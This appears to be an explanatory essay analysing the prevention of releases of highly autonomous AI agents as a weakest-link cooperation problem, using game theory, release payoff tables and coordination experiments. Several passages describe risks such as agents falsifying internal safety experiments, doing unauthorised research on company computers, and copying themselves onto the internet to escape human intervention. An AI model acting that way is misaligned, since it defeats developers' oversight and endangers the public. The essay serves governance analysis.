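# Preventing the Release of Highly Autonomous AI Agents as a Weakest-Link Cooperation Problem

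## What is to be prevented, and why it is called a weakest-link problem

An AI agent is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a web browser or a company's computers, instead of only answering questions. A highly autonomous agent pursues open-ended goals over long periods and chooses its own actions with little human approval. Some researchers fear that a single dangerous agent of this kind could harm people everywhere, including in countries whose own developers had not released one. Economists call a public good "weakest-link" when the smallest contribution determines how much of it everyone gets. If safety from such agents is a weakest-link good, it depends almost entirely on the least careful AI developer, and raising the average standard of conduct among developers achieves little.

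### What counts as a highly autonomous agent

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find it among the leading companies too. OpenAI defines agents by what users can leave to them, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls a search tool once and a program that works towards a goal over many steps can both be called agents.

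The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, focuses more narrowly on systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Plenty of software has one or two of these properties. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it mostly supplies information for its user to act on. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only people had all three to a high degree, and that a machine that did could replace people instead of assisting them.

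Autonomy came later than the other two, and Aguirre uses simple arithmetic to show why. An agent that must get all twenty steps of a task right needs about 97 per cent reliability on each step to finish half the time. At 99.5 per cent, it would finish nine times in ten. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore turn a system that needs constant help into one that a user can leave alone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on building autonomous systems called generalist agents, which would plan and act across almost all the tasks that people can do.

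Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. For agents, it uses the five levels proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which depend on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The 2025 paper illustrates the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the agent's model and tools the same at each level. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent does the research and stops only when it needs a password or a sign-off. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and until then the user can only read the activity log or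 press an emergency off-switch.

Two other papers use different scales. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use three levels from a 1990 model of control systems: achieving set objectives, adapting to a changing environment, and developing new objectives independently. They count an AI as fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives and no human responsibly oversees it.

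These scales rate even ordinary products differently. Take a coding agent that writes and runs programs but has to ask its user before every change. Feng and colleagues would place it low, because the user is involved throughout. Mitchell and colleagues would place it at or near the top, because it creates and executes code. Adewumi and colleagues would consider it far from fully autonomous, because a person set its objective, but the same would be true of an agent that pursued a user's goal for months without supervision. The user's role is the most useful measure here, because it tracks whether anyone can intervene. A highly autonomous agent is therefore one at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, or at level 4 with approvals so rare or perfunctory that they stop very little. Feng and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the distinction between those levels. They argue that an agent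 that needs one simple approval before it can earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs none.

Autonomy alone does not make an agent dangerous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day with no one watching. This agent is highly autonomous but can do very little. That is why the definition must keep Aguirre's other two properties, and why the paper has separate scales for generality and for the complexity of an agent's goals.

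Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for permission constantly. This is much less reassuring once other people have a copy of the model and the program around it, because they can delete the step that asks for permission. Deleting it takes an afternoon's work and raises the agent's autonomy from low to high without making it more capable.

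### Building, internal use and release

People often talk of "deploying" or "launching" an agent without saying which of three acts they mean. Building an agent means training the model and writing the software that lets it act. Using it internally means running it on the company's own machines for its own work. Releasing it means putting the agent, or the model and software needed to run it, where its maker can no longer reliably stop it.

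"Release" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A company that sells access to an agent on its own servers has not released it, because the company can still close an account or shut down the whole service. A company that publishes open weights (a trained model's parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter) has released the model, and so has a lone programmer who posts a complete working agent, including its model.

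Mitchell and colleagues, Adewumi and colleagues, and Aguirre all object to building highly autonomous agents. Aguirre wants developers to make "Tool AI" instead, which may be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. Preventing only the release of such agents is a smaller demand, and it leaves some dangers from their use inside AI companies. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe how agents used inside a company might falsify safety experiments or use its computers for unauthorised research. They also point out that in 2025 the American and British government institutes for AI safety tested models only before external deployment and could not track what companies ran internally, so outsiders might know nothing about an agent until its release.

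An agent can also get out without anyone at the company deciding to release it. Clymer and colleagues discuss theft, in which attackers copy the software, and self-proliferation, in which the agent copies itself onto the internet and acquires resources there. In either case, the company cannot stop the copy. To prevent both, they recommend security that can withstand very well-resourced attackers and the company's own AI, and they expect this to take years of work. A company that intends not to release an agent may still be the weak link if it secures its servers poorly.

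Release can be irreversible for several reasons, most obviously because model files are easy to copy exactly. Once other people have downloaded a model, its maker can take down the original page but cannot delete their copies. New models also spread fast. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

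An agent might also copy itself. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) raised the possibility that autonomous systems would copy themselves across the world's servers to escape human intervention, as computer worms already do. A worm stays roughly as capable as its author made it, but Clymer and colleagues worry that an escaped agent could keep improving and become extremely dangerous only after months or years, when nobody may know where the copies are. This is a conjecture about future systems. Some releases may not be permanent, since a large model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run. But the off-switch, the only control left to the user of a level 5 agent, works only on the copy it belongs to.

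### Public goods and how contributions combine

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person's use does not diminish. It is global if it benefits people worldwide. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) sets out the standard contrasts with other kinds of goods. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can exclude others and each barrel can be burned only once. Satellite networks can serve one more user at no loss to the rest, but their operators can refuse service. It is hard to keep anyone from catching ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods because they meet both conditions.

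Such goods tend to be in short supply because each party can benefit from what others provide without paying for it. Blomquist and colleagues see this in AI, where a company pays for its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. The public-good framing already had some support among scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported that experts meeting in Venice had issued a joint statement calling for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good, because loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

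Safety from release fits the definition well, but it is only part of AI safety. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) names three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Holding agents back bears on chaos and loss of control. It does nothing about concentration of power and could make it worse, since a few companies would keep the strongest agents to themselves. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of capable AI may distribute its benefits, strengthen defences against misuse and make power less concentrated. They still advise caution where models could quickly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, until someone has shown that society can withstand the resulting attacks.

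Public goods also differ in how contributions combine into the total. Economists call the rule for combining them the aggregation technology, and four such rules matter most.

Under summation, every contribution adds to the total. When neighbours pick up litter in a park, each bag makes the park cleaner, whoever fills it. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If students post their lecture notes for the class, everyone reads the best set and the others add almost nothing. A threshold good requires a minimum total contribution and is worth nothing below it. If it takes six people to lift a fallen tree off the road, five people leave the road blocked. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution to it. If one resident props open the front door of a block of flats, strangers can get in even if everyone else always shuts it.

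*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* credits Hirshleifer (1983) with the classic illustration of the weakest-link rule, an island whose people build dykes against flooding. Suppose five households each look after a stretch of dyke, and four build to three metres while the fifth builds to one. The island is then protected only against water up to one metre, even though the tallest stretch is three metres high and the heights sum to thirteen. An extra metre of dyke improves the island's protection only if it is added to the low stretch.

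### The claim about release

For AI agents, restraint takes the place of the dykes. Restraint means not releasing a highly autonomous and dangerous agent although one could. The strongest form of the claim is that if any single release exposes everyone, everyone's safety from release equals the restraint of the least restrained actor. If twenty companies have such an agent, and nineteen keep theirs on guarded servers but the twentieth publishes, the world is as exposed as if all twenty had published. No extra caution by the nineteen would have made a difference.

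The words "although one could" make this problem different from the island's. A household too poor to build leaves a gap in the dyke, but an actor unable to make or obtain a dangerous agent does not weaken prevention, because it has nothing to release. Only actors with the means to release such an agent can be the weakest link, and a newcomer becomes a possible weakest link as soon as it acquires those means.

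Several works make weaker versions of the claim. In an introduction to AI governance, the team at AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme, noted that bad decisions by a minority of the people who matter, perhaps even by a single well-meaning actor, might be enough to cause catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases its case for international dialogue partly on the fact that AI accidents and misuse in one country can do harm in any other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies, arguing that strong security at one gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit. These are reasons to take the weakest-link description seriously, but limited protection is still some protection, and harm that can cross borders need not reach everybody, so they don't show that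 the world's safety strictly equals one actor's restraint.

Blomquist and colleagues apply aggregation rules to AI most directly, matching three rules to different parts of AI safety. They apply aggregate effort, roughly what economists call summation, to the joint development of standards for assessing safety, which they compare to the regulation of ozone-damaging chemicals. They apply the best-shot rule to breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), where they would concentrate resources on the hardest technical problems and then distribute the solution. They apply the weakest-link rule to the danger that unsafe development in any one place creates risks for everyone. They therefore argue that basic safety capabilities and monitoring should have priority in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease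 control needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak can start anywhere.

The sorting is slightly imprecise. Under aggregate effort, they warn of "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with lighter rules. But if developers can move freely, the laxest country sets the effective standard for them all, which is weakest-link reasoning. The inference about monitoring rests on the analogy with disease, with no model or data behind it. It also best suits weak links that lack means, because training and equipment help a government that wants to supervise its developers but cannot. They do little about a competent developer who has decided to publish.

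Two of their other points complicate the remedy. Safety measures often need advanced AI techniques, so sharing the measures can spread the capabilities too, which they call the safety-capability paradox. Helping a weak link might therefore give an actor with no highly autonomous agent to release the means to build one. They also fear that talk of a global public good could dilute responsibility. A handful of countries may create most of the risk, and the leading developers and their governments may feel less answerable for safety if it is everyone's task.

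The strongest form of the claim needs three assumptions:

- **Many actors are able to release a dangerous agent.** If only one company could, its own government could deal with it, and there would be no other links to worry about. The more actors there are, the likelier it is that one of them is reckless, and the harder it is to find out which.
- **One release is enough for global harm.** If the harm grew with the number of agents at large, every actor who held back would reduce it, and summation would be the better description. If serious harm began only after a certain number of releases, the problem would have a threshold.
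- **Nobody can undo a release.** If some government or company could find and shut down every copy in time, or shield everyone from the effects, the most capable responder would make up for the least restrained developer. Safety would then look more like a best-shot good.

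## How the weakest-link model works, and how people play it

The economist Jack Hirshleifer put the weakest-link rule into a formula in 1983. If n people contribute amounts x1, x2 and so on up to xn, the amount X of the public good that all of them enjoy is

X = min(x1, x2, ..., xn)

where "min" picks out the smallest number in the list. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that people supplying such a good would fall short of the ideal amount by much less than they do when contributions add up. Laboratory experiments bear him out for pairs of people and contradict him for groups of a dozen. That difference matters for AI, because the number of actors able to release a dangerous agent may grow.

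### Why contributions match

On the island described earlier, the four households that built higher than the fifth wasted their extra metres. If they had known how high the fifth would build, they would have built only that high.

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own choice. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) works out every Nash equilibrium under the weakest-link rule. Each player has a preferred level, which is the height they would choose if their own stretch were the lowest and so set the protection for everybody. A player's best reply is to match the lowest of the other stretches, up to that preferred level.

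Suppose the five households' preferred heights are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 metres. Any common height from zero to two metres is an equilibrium. If everyone has built to 1.5 metres, a household that builds higher pays more but gets no extra protection, and one that builds lower loses protection that is worth more to it than the money it saves. A common height of 2.5 metres would not last, because the household that prefers two metres would cut back to that height and the others would follow.

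The theory therefore allows a range of outcomes, which all five households rank in the same order. They all prefer two metres to 1.5, and 1.5 to nothing. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest equilibrium, since nobody has a reason to object to it. Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments have not supported this prediction.

Even the highest equilibrium may be too low. Four of the households would like more than two metres, and together they might be willing to pay more for the extra height than it would cost the first household to build it. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction published under the same title, redrew his diagram for two people to show that the efficient amount lies between the lower and higher preferred levels, while the equilibrium stays at the lower one.

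The incentive to free ride is nevertheless much weaker than under summation. Suppose contributing costs each of five households 3, and the good is worth 10 to each of them if all five contribute. Under summation, each contribution adds 2 to everyone's benefit. A household that skips saves 3 and loses 2, so if the other four contribute, it ends up with 8 instead of 7. All five have the same incentive to skip, so nobody contributes and they all get nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, a household that skips when the other four contribute also saves 3, but it loses the entire 10 because the minimum falls to zero, and it ends up with 0 instead of 7.

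The same rule makes mistrust damaging. A household that expects even one neighbour to skip should skip too, because its own contribution of 3 would achieve nothing. Under summation, every contribution still adds something.

### The weaker-link form

Few real goods depend on the smallest contribution alone. Hirshleifer's correction also gives a formula for intermediate cases, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight that is smaller for larger contributions, and adds the results. This is an ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 1, 3 and 3 produce a total of 3.25. One more unit from the smallest contributor would add 1, while one more from either of the others would add only 0.25.

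Cornes and Hartley use a different formula, in which a single number, ρ (rho), controls how much the smallest contribution dominates:

G = (b1·g1^ρ + b2·g2^ρ + ... + bn·gn^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here G is the amount of the public good, each g is a contribution and each b is a weight. With contributions of 1 and 3, each weighted one half, G is their average, 2, at ρ = 1. It falls to 1.5 at ρ = −1 and about 1.07 at ρ = −10, and approaches the minimum, 1, as ρ goes towards minus infinity. Cornes and Hartley prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, every weaker-link game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium. As ρ goes towards minus infinity, that equilibrium approaches one of the many weakest-link equilibria, but usually not the best one. This is a theoretical reason to doubt Hirshleifer's optimism, separate from the experiments.

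Free riding can also return under the weaker-link form. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) shows this with a small game in which two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each gets a benefit of 8 and keeps 4 after costs. If one drops to 1 unit, the benefit falls to 6.5 but its own cost falls to 2, so it keeps 4.5. The other is left with 2.5 and does better by dropping to zero, which gives it 3. They end up with one country contributing a single unit and keeping 1, and the other contributing nothing and keeping 3, although both would have kept 4 if they had each contributed 2. A second version, in which extra units lose their value more slowly, has seven equilibria, including the one where both contribute fully.

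Softening the weakest-link rule allows protection to survive one actor's failure, but it also gives each actor more reason to leave the work to others.

### Helping the weakest contributor

If a poor country's stretch of dyke is the lowest, its richer neighbours can gain by raising it. They might send money or build the extra height themselves. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) describes this choice, which richer countries faced over smallpox.

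Giving a country cash and building part of its dyke sometimes have the same effect. Suppose a poor country spends half its money on its dyke, which costs 1 per metre. With 4 to spend, it builds two metres. If a neighbour gives it 2 in cash, it has 6 and builds three metres. If the neighbour instead supplies two finished metres, the country still wants three in total, so it builds only one and spends the money it saves on other things. Either way, a gift worth 2 raises the dyke by one metre.

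When the gift is larger, it matters whether it comes as money or as finished dyke. A cash gift of 6 leaves the poor country with 10, and it builds five metres. If the donor builds six metres of dyke instead, the poor country ends up with six, because it cannot cut its own building below zero. Help in kind is also better when the donor can build more cheaply, and money is better when local workers can build more cheaply. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, compared the two in a laboratory and found that the result depended on how much the countries differed in size.

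Giving a grant to an AI developer with poor security is like giving cash, since the developer might spend it on training a larger model. Sending engineers to secure its servers is like giving a finished section of dyke, though the developer could respond by shrinking its own security team.

Wealthy countries may also free ride on one another when a poor country needs help, as the economists Wolfgang Buchholz and Todd Sandler point out. Suppose raising the poor country's dyke costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of three rich countries. Together they gain 12, but none will pay 6 alone for a benefit of 4. If the cost is only 3, any one of them would pay if it had to, but each would rather wait for another to do so. The poor country's contribution follows the weakest-link rule, but the donations to it add up, so the donors face the usual free-rider problem of summation.

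Donors may not know who needs help, either. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study players who know their own costs but not each other's. In the best equilibrium, lowering even one player's likely costs benefits everyone. But they also find that sharing technology can achieve nothing, and that making the players more alike can leave them worse off.

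### A release game

Restraint fits Hirshleifer's formula if holding back counts as 1 and releasing counts as 0. The minimum is then 1 only if every capable actor holds back. An actor that holds back gives up whatever it would have gained by releasing, and the size of that gain determines what kind of game the actors are in.

Suppose two developers each have a dangerous agent ready. Any release costs each of them 10 in expectation, for instance a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. A second release adds nothing to this, because the first has already exposed everyone. Suppose too that a developer that releases gains 4, whether or not the other does the same. One developer's payoffs are then:

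| | Other holds back | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Release | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

If the other developer holds back, holding back gives 0 and releasing gives −6, so it is better to hold back. If the other releases, the damage happens either way, but holding back gives −10 and releasing gives −6, so it is better to release. This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers restraint only if it is sure the other will hold back. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both release, and both developers prefer the first.

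Whether holding back is a developer's better choice depends on q, the probability that everyone else holds back. Holding back yields −10 × (1 − q) on average, while releasing always yields −6, so holding back is better when q is above 0.4. With one rival, 40 per cent confidence is enough. Restraint is much harder to sustain with more rivals, even if the payoffs stay the same. If nineteen rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 95 per cent likely to hold back for the chance that all nineteen do so to reach 40 per cent.

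Now suppose a developer that releases alone gains 15, perhaps because it wins all the users, while each gains only 4 if both release:

| | Other holds back | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Release | 15 − 10 = 5 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

If the other developer holds back, a developer gets 5 by releasing and 0 by holding back. If the other releases, it gets −6 by releasing and −10 by holding back. Releasing is better either way, so both developers release and get −6 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot fix it, because a developer that fully trusts its rival to hold back still gains 5 by releasing.

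The two games differ in whether the prize for releasing alone exceeds the developer's own expected loss of 10. In the second game, a penalty of 3 on any release doesn't change the developers' choices, because a lone releaser still gains 2. A penalty of 6 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does. A developer that releases then gets −1 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −12 instead of −10 if the other also releases. The penalty works only if someone can identify the releaser and enforce the penalty, which is harder with an anonymous programmer than with a large company.

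The 10 in these tables is each actor's estimate of its own loss. It leaves out everyone else's losses, so two developers could both be happy to release something terrible for the rest of the world. The estimate also depends on how likely the actor thinks disaster is. A developer that puts the chance at 1 per cent, where others put it at 10, expects to lose 1 and gain 4. It will release regardless of what anyone else does and see no dilemma. The tables also leave out how fast developers build, which is the central choice in models of AI racing.

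### The arithmetic of many hands

A release can also result from an accident, a theft or a change of management, so it helps to assign each actor a yearly probability of release. If releases by different actors are independent, the chance of a year without any release is the product of each actor's chance of going that year without one.

Take twenty actors, of whom nineteen have a 1 per cent chance of releasing in a given year and one has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of no release is 0.99 multiplied by itself nineteen times, which is about 0.83, and then by 0.5. That comes to about 41 per cent. Two programmes could improve it:

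| Change | Calculation | Chance of no release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99^19 × 0.5 | 41% |
| Halve the risk at all nineteen careful actors | 0.995^19 × 0.5 | 45% |
| Bring the reckless actor down to 1% | 0.99^20 | 82% |

Working with the one reckless actor does far more than working with the other nineteen. This is the form of the weakest-link idea most useful for policy, but the model multiplies the actors' chances of staying safe, so it behaves like a weaker-link good. A one-point cut in the reckless actor's risk raises the chance of a safe year by about 0.83 points, only twice the roughly 0.42 points gained from the same cut in a careful actor's risk. The reckless actor dominates the result because it has 49 points of excess risk to remove and the others have hardly any.

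Once the reckless actor has improved, the total risk depends mainly on how many actors there are. Halving the risk at all twenty raises the chance of a safe year from 82 to about 90 per cent, roughly twice the gain from halving it at the other nineteen before the reckless actor improved. Even at 1 per cent each, twenty actors have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through five years without a release. Sixty-nine actors at 1 per cent are together as dangerous as one at 50 per cent, but a policy aimed only at the worst offender would miss them.

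The reckless actor also affects the careful ones through the assurance game. Each careful actor sees a chance of about 42 per cent that all the others will hold back for the year, just above the 40 per cent needed to make restraint worthwhile. If the reckless actor's risk of releasing rose from 50 to 60 per cent, that chance would drop to about 33 per cent, and the careful actors would do better to release too. Their decisions would then no longer be independent, and the multiplication above would overstate the chance that everyone holds back.

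### The unilateralist's curse

None of this requires anyone to be selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. In one example, any of twenty technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic country judges that the benefits exceed the costs. It goes ahead and lowers the global temperature by almost a degree, which determines the outcome for all twenty.

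In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N actors estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(−V) is the probability that one actor correctly sees a harmful initiative as harmful, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty, even though nobody is biased and the average of the twenty estimates would probably be right.

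The curse is worst for things that are only moderately bad. If V is −2, the chance that at least one of twenty actors releases the agent falls to about 37 per cent, and at −3 it is under 3 per cent. Halving the errors has the same effect as doubling the harm. Better tests of what an agent can do would therefore help considerably, provided every actor who could release it saw and believed the results.

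Publishing dangerous information has the same structure. Bostrom and colleagues write that in the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the harm of helping other countries get the bomb.

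As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Actors can share their evidence and debate it, though this may be slow, and sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous in itself. They can also correct for the curse privately. An actor's decision to go ahead settles the matter only if everyone else has decided against it, so the actor should count those decisions as evidence against going ahead. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, each actor should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Finally, an actor can defer to the group while still believing that the group is wrong.

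Conformity can block beneficial releases. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If twenty developers all had to approve a beneficial release, with a true value of +1 and the same errors as before, at least one would block it 97 per cent of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay opposing the principle, stresses a concession in the original paper that history does not clearly show more conformity would have been better. The objection is fair. Many useful inventions and disclosures came from people who ignored a majority, and the formula makes unilateral action look bad partly because the worked cases start with a harmful initiative. But the objection's force depends on whether mistakes can be corrected, and a released agent may keep running, whereas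 a bad book can go out of print. A developer about to publish will also usually believe that its agent belongs with the useful inventions, so the principle requires restraint from the people least likely to think they need it.

### From pairs to large groups in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987; journal version 1989) tested the theory on pairs of players under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When the players moved one after the other, the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot. When they chose at the same time, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

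The order of moves matters because people copy what they see. In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found that participants in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution in their group, as the theory recommends. A single low contribution can therefore lower everyone else's.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 how far effort can fall. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes their design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, usually for ten rounds. Each round paid a player 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. Everyone got $1.30 if they all chose 7 and 70 cents if they all chose 1, but a player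 who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents.

Although the best outcome was obvious and nobody could gain by departing from it, all seven groups fell to a minimum of 1 after the third round and stayed there. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In the first round of this version, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth, 96 per cent did. When the cost came back, choices fell again, and within five rounds 84 per cent had chosen 1. The players had understood the game, but they rightly did not trust fifteen strangers to choose 7.

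The outcome was different with two players. In pairs that stayed together, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When players got a new partner every round, their choices showed no clear trend, because players can learn that patience is rewarded only if they keep the same partner.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of several similar experiments. The table gives the share of groups whose lowest choice in the fifth round was the best possible, 7, or the worst, 1:

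| Players per group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The same calculation as in the release game explains much of this. If the choice is between 7 and 1, then 7 is worth the risk only when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but with fifteen others, each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so. Cooperation breaks down in surprisingly small groups. Groups of three were already more likely to end up at 1 than at 7, and more than three companies may be able to build a highly autonomous agent.

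### Growing a group, and choosing its members

Weber wondered whether large organisations come to cooperate by starting small. He used the same game with every payment 40 cents lower. Five groups began with twelve students, and in all five the minimum fell to 1. Twelve other groups began with two students, who played several rounds together. The rest then joined, usually one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew.

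In nine of these growing groups, newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. Three of the nine still had a minimum of 7 when they reached twelve players, which no group of that size had done before. Two others had minimums of 5 and 3. The remaining four did worse, and three of them had fallen to 1 at full size. In the other three growing groups, newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, and the minimum in all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose less than 7 on their first turn, so no one person was responsible for the collapse.

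These numbers are small, and when Weber counted each group as a single observation, the difference between the growing groups with a visible history and the groups that began at twelve was significant only by a lenient test. In a related experiment, a participant acting as manager decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers went too fast, but two of them started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber says clearly that his results do not show how to rescue a large group that has already collapsed.

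*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports better results when players could leave their group or merge with another. Large, efficient groups formed in most of the experiment's communities. Small groups set a norm of full effort and did not panic over an occasional low choice, and most doubters came to follow the norm.

The leading AI companies might take some encouragement from this. A few of them could establish a habit of restraint, record it publicly, and expect newcomers to adopt it. But players in Yang and colleagues' game could leave a bad group, whereas nobody can leave a world in which someone has released a dangerous agent. A company also gains the ability to release one by training a model or copying someone else's, whether or not the companies already in the group have accepted it.

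### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the games above knew exactly what each choice would lead to, but AI developers do not know how capable an agent has to be before its release is dangerous. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested this kind of uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, with 580 students in Vienna playing in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest 50 cents each, and every token contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed its target, everyone lost €15. In the weakest-link version, every member had to contribute at least the target amount, which was 15 tokens in some groups and an unknown number from 10 to 20 in others. In the summation version, the group needed a total of 150 tokens, or an unknown total from 100 to 200. A third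 set of groups faced a narrower range around the same targets. The students played once without communicating. They then moved to new groups, made nonbinding announcements of what they intended to give and what the group should give, and played again.

The chances of reaching the target were:

| | No pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known target | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, widely uncertain target | 2% | 15% |
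| Summation, known target | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, widely uncertain target | 37% | 50% |

With a known target and pledges, the weakest-link groups did best of all, and 99 per cent of their members gave 15 tokens or more. They did much worse when the target was uncertain. Even when the range was narrow, from 14 to 16 tokens, their average chance of success with pledges was only 46 per cent. In theory, they should have coped better with uncertainty than the summation groups, because with a widely uncertain target the weakest-link game has a cooperative equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20 tokens, while the summation game has none. The weakest-link groups appear to have done badly partly because they had eleven such equilibria to choose from.

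Average contributions in the weakest-link groups were about the same with and without uncertainty, but a small minority behaved differently. With a wide range, 5 per cent of the students gave nothing and 17 per cent gave fewer than 15 tokens. If each of ten people independently has a 17 per cent chance of giving fewer than 15, all ten will give at least 15 only about 16 per cent of the time. In the summation groups, generous members could make up for those who gave little.

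The summation result is less secure. Two earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, on which Carlsson and colleagues modelled theirs, found that uncertainty sharply reduced cooperation under summation too. In one, the success rate fell from 80 to 7 per cent. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students kept their pledges more faithfully, and note that the earlier players had five practice rounds to learn what others were like. The finding on pledges seems more secure, since it held in both versions of the game. It suggests that a clear, agreed line, such as a rule against releasing any agent that passes a particular test, would help even if nobody could enforce it. Under a vague promise to be careful with dangerous agents, each developer would draw its own line, and the outcome would depend on the least strict one.

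### What students and small stakes leave untested

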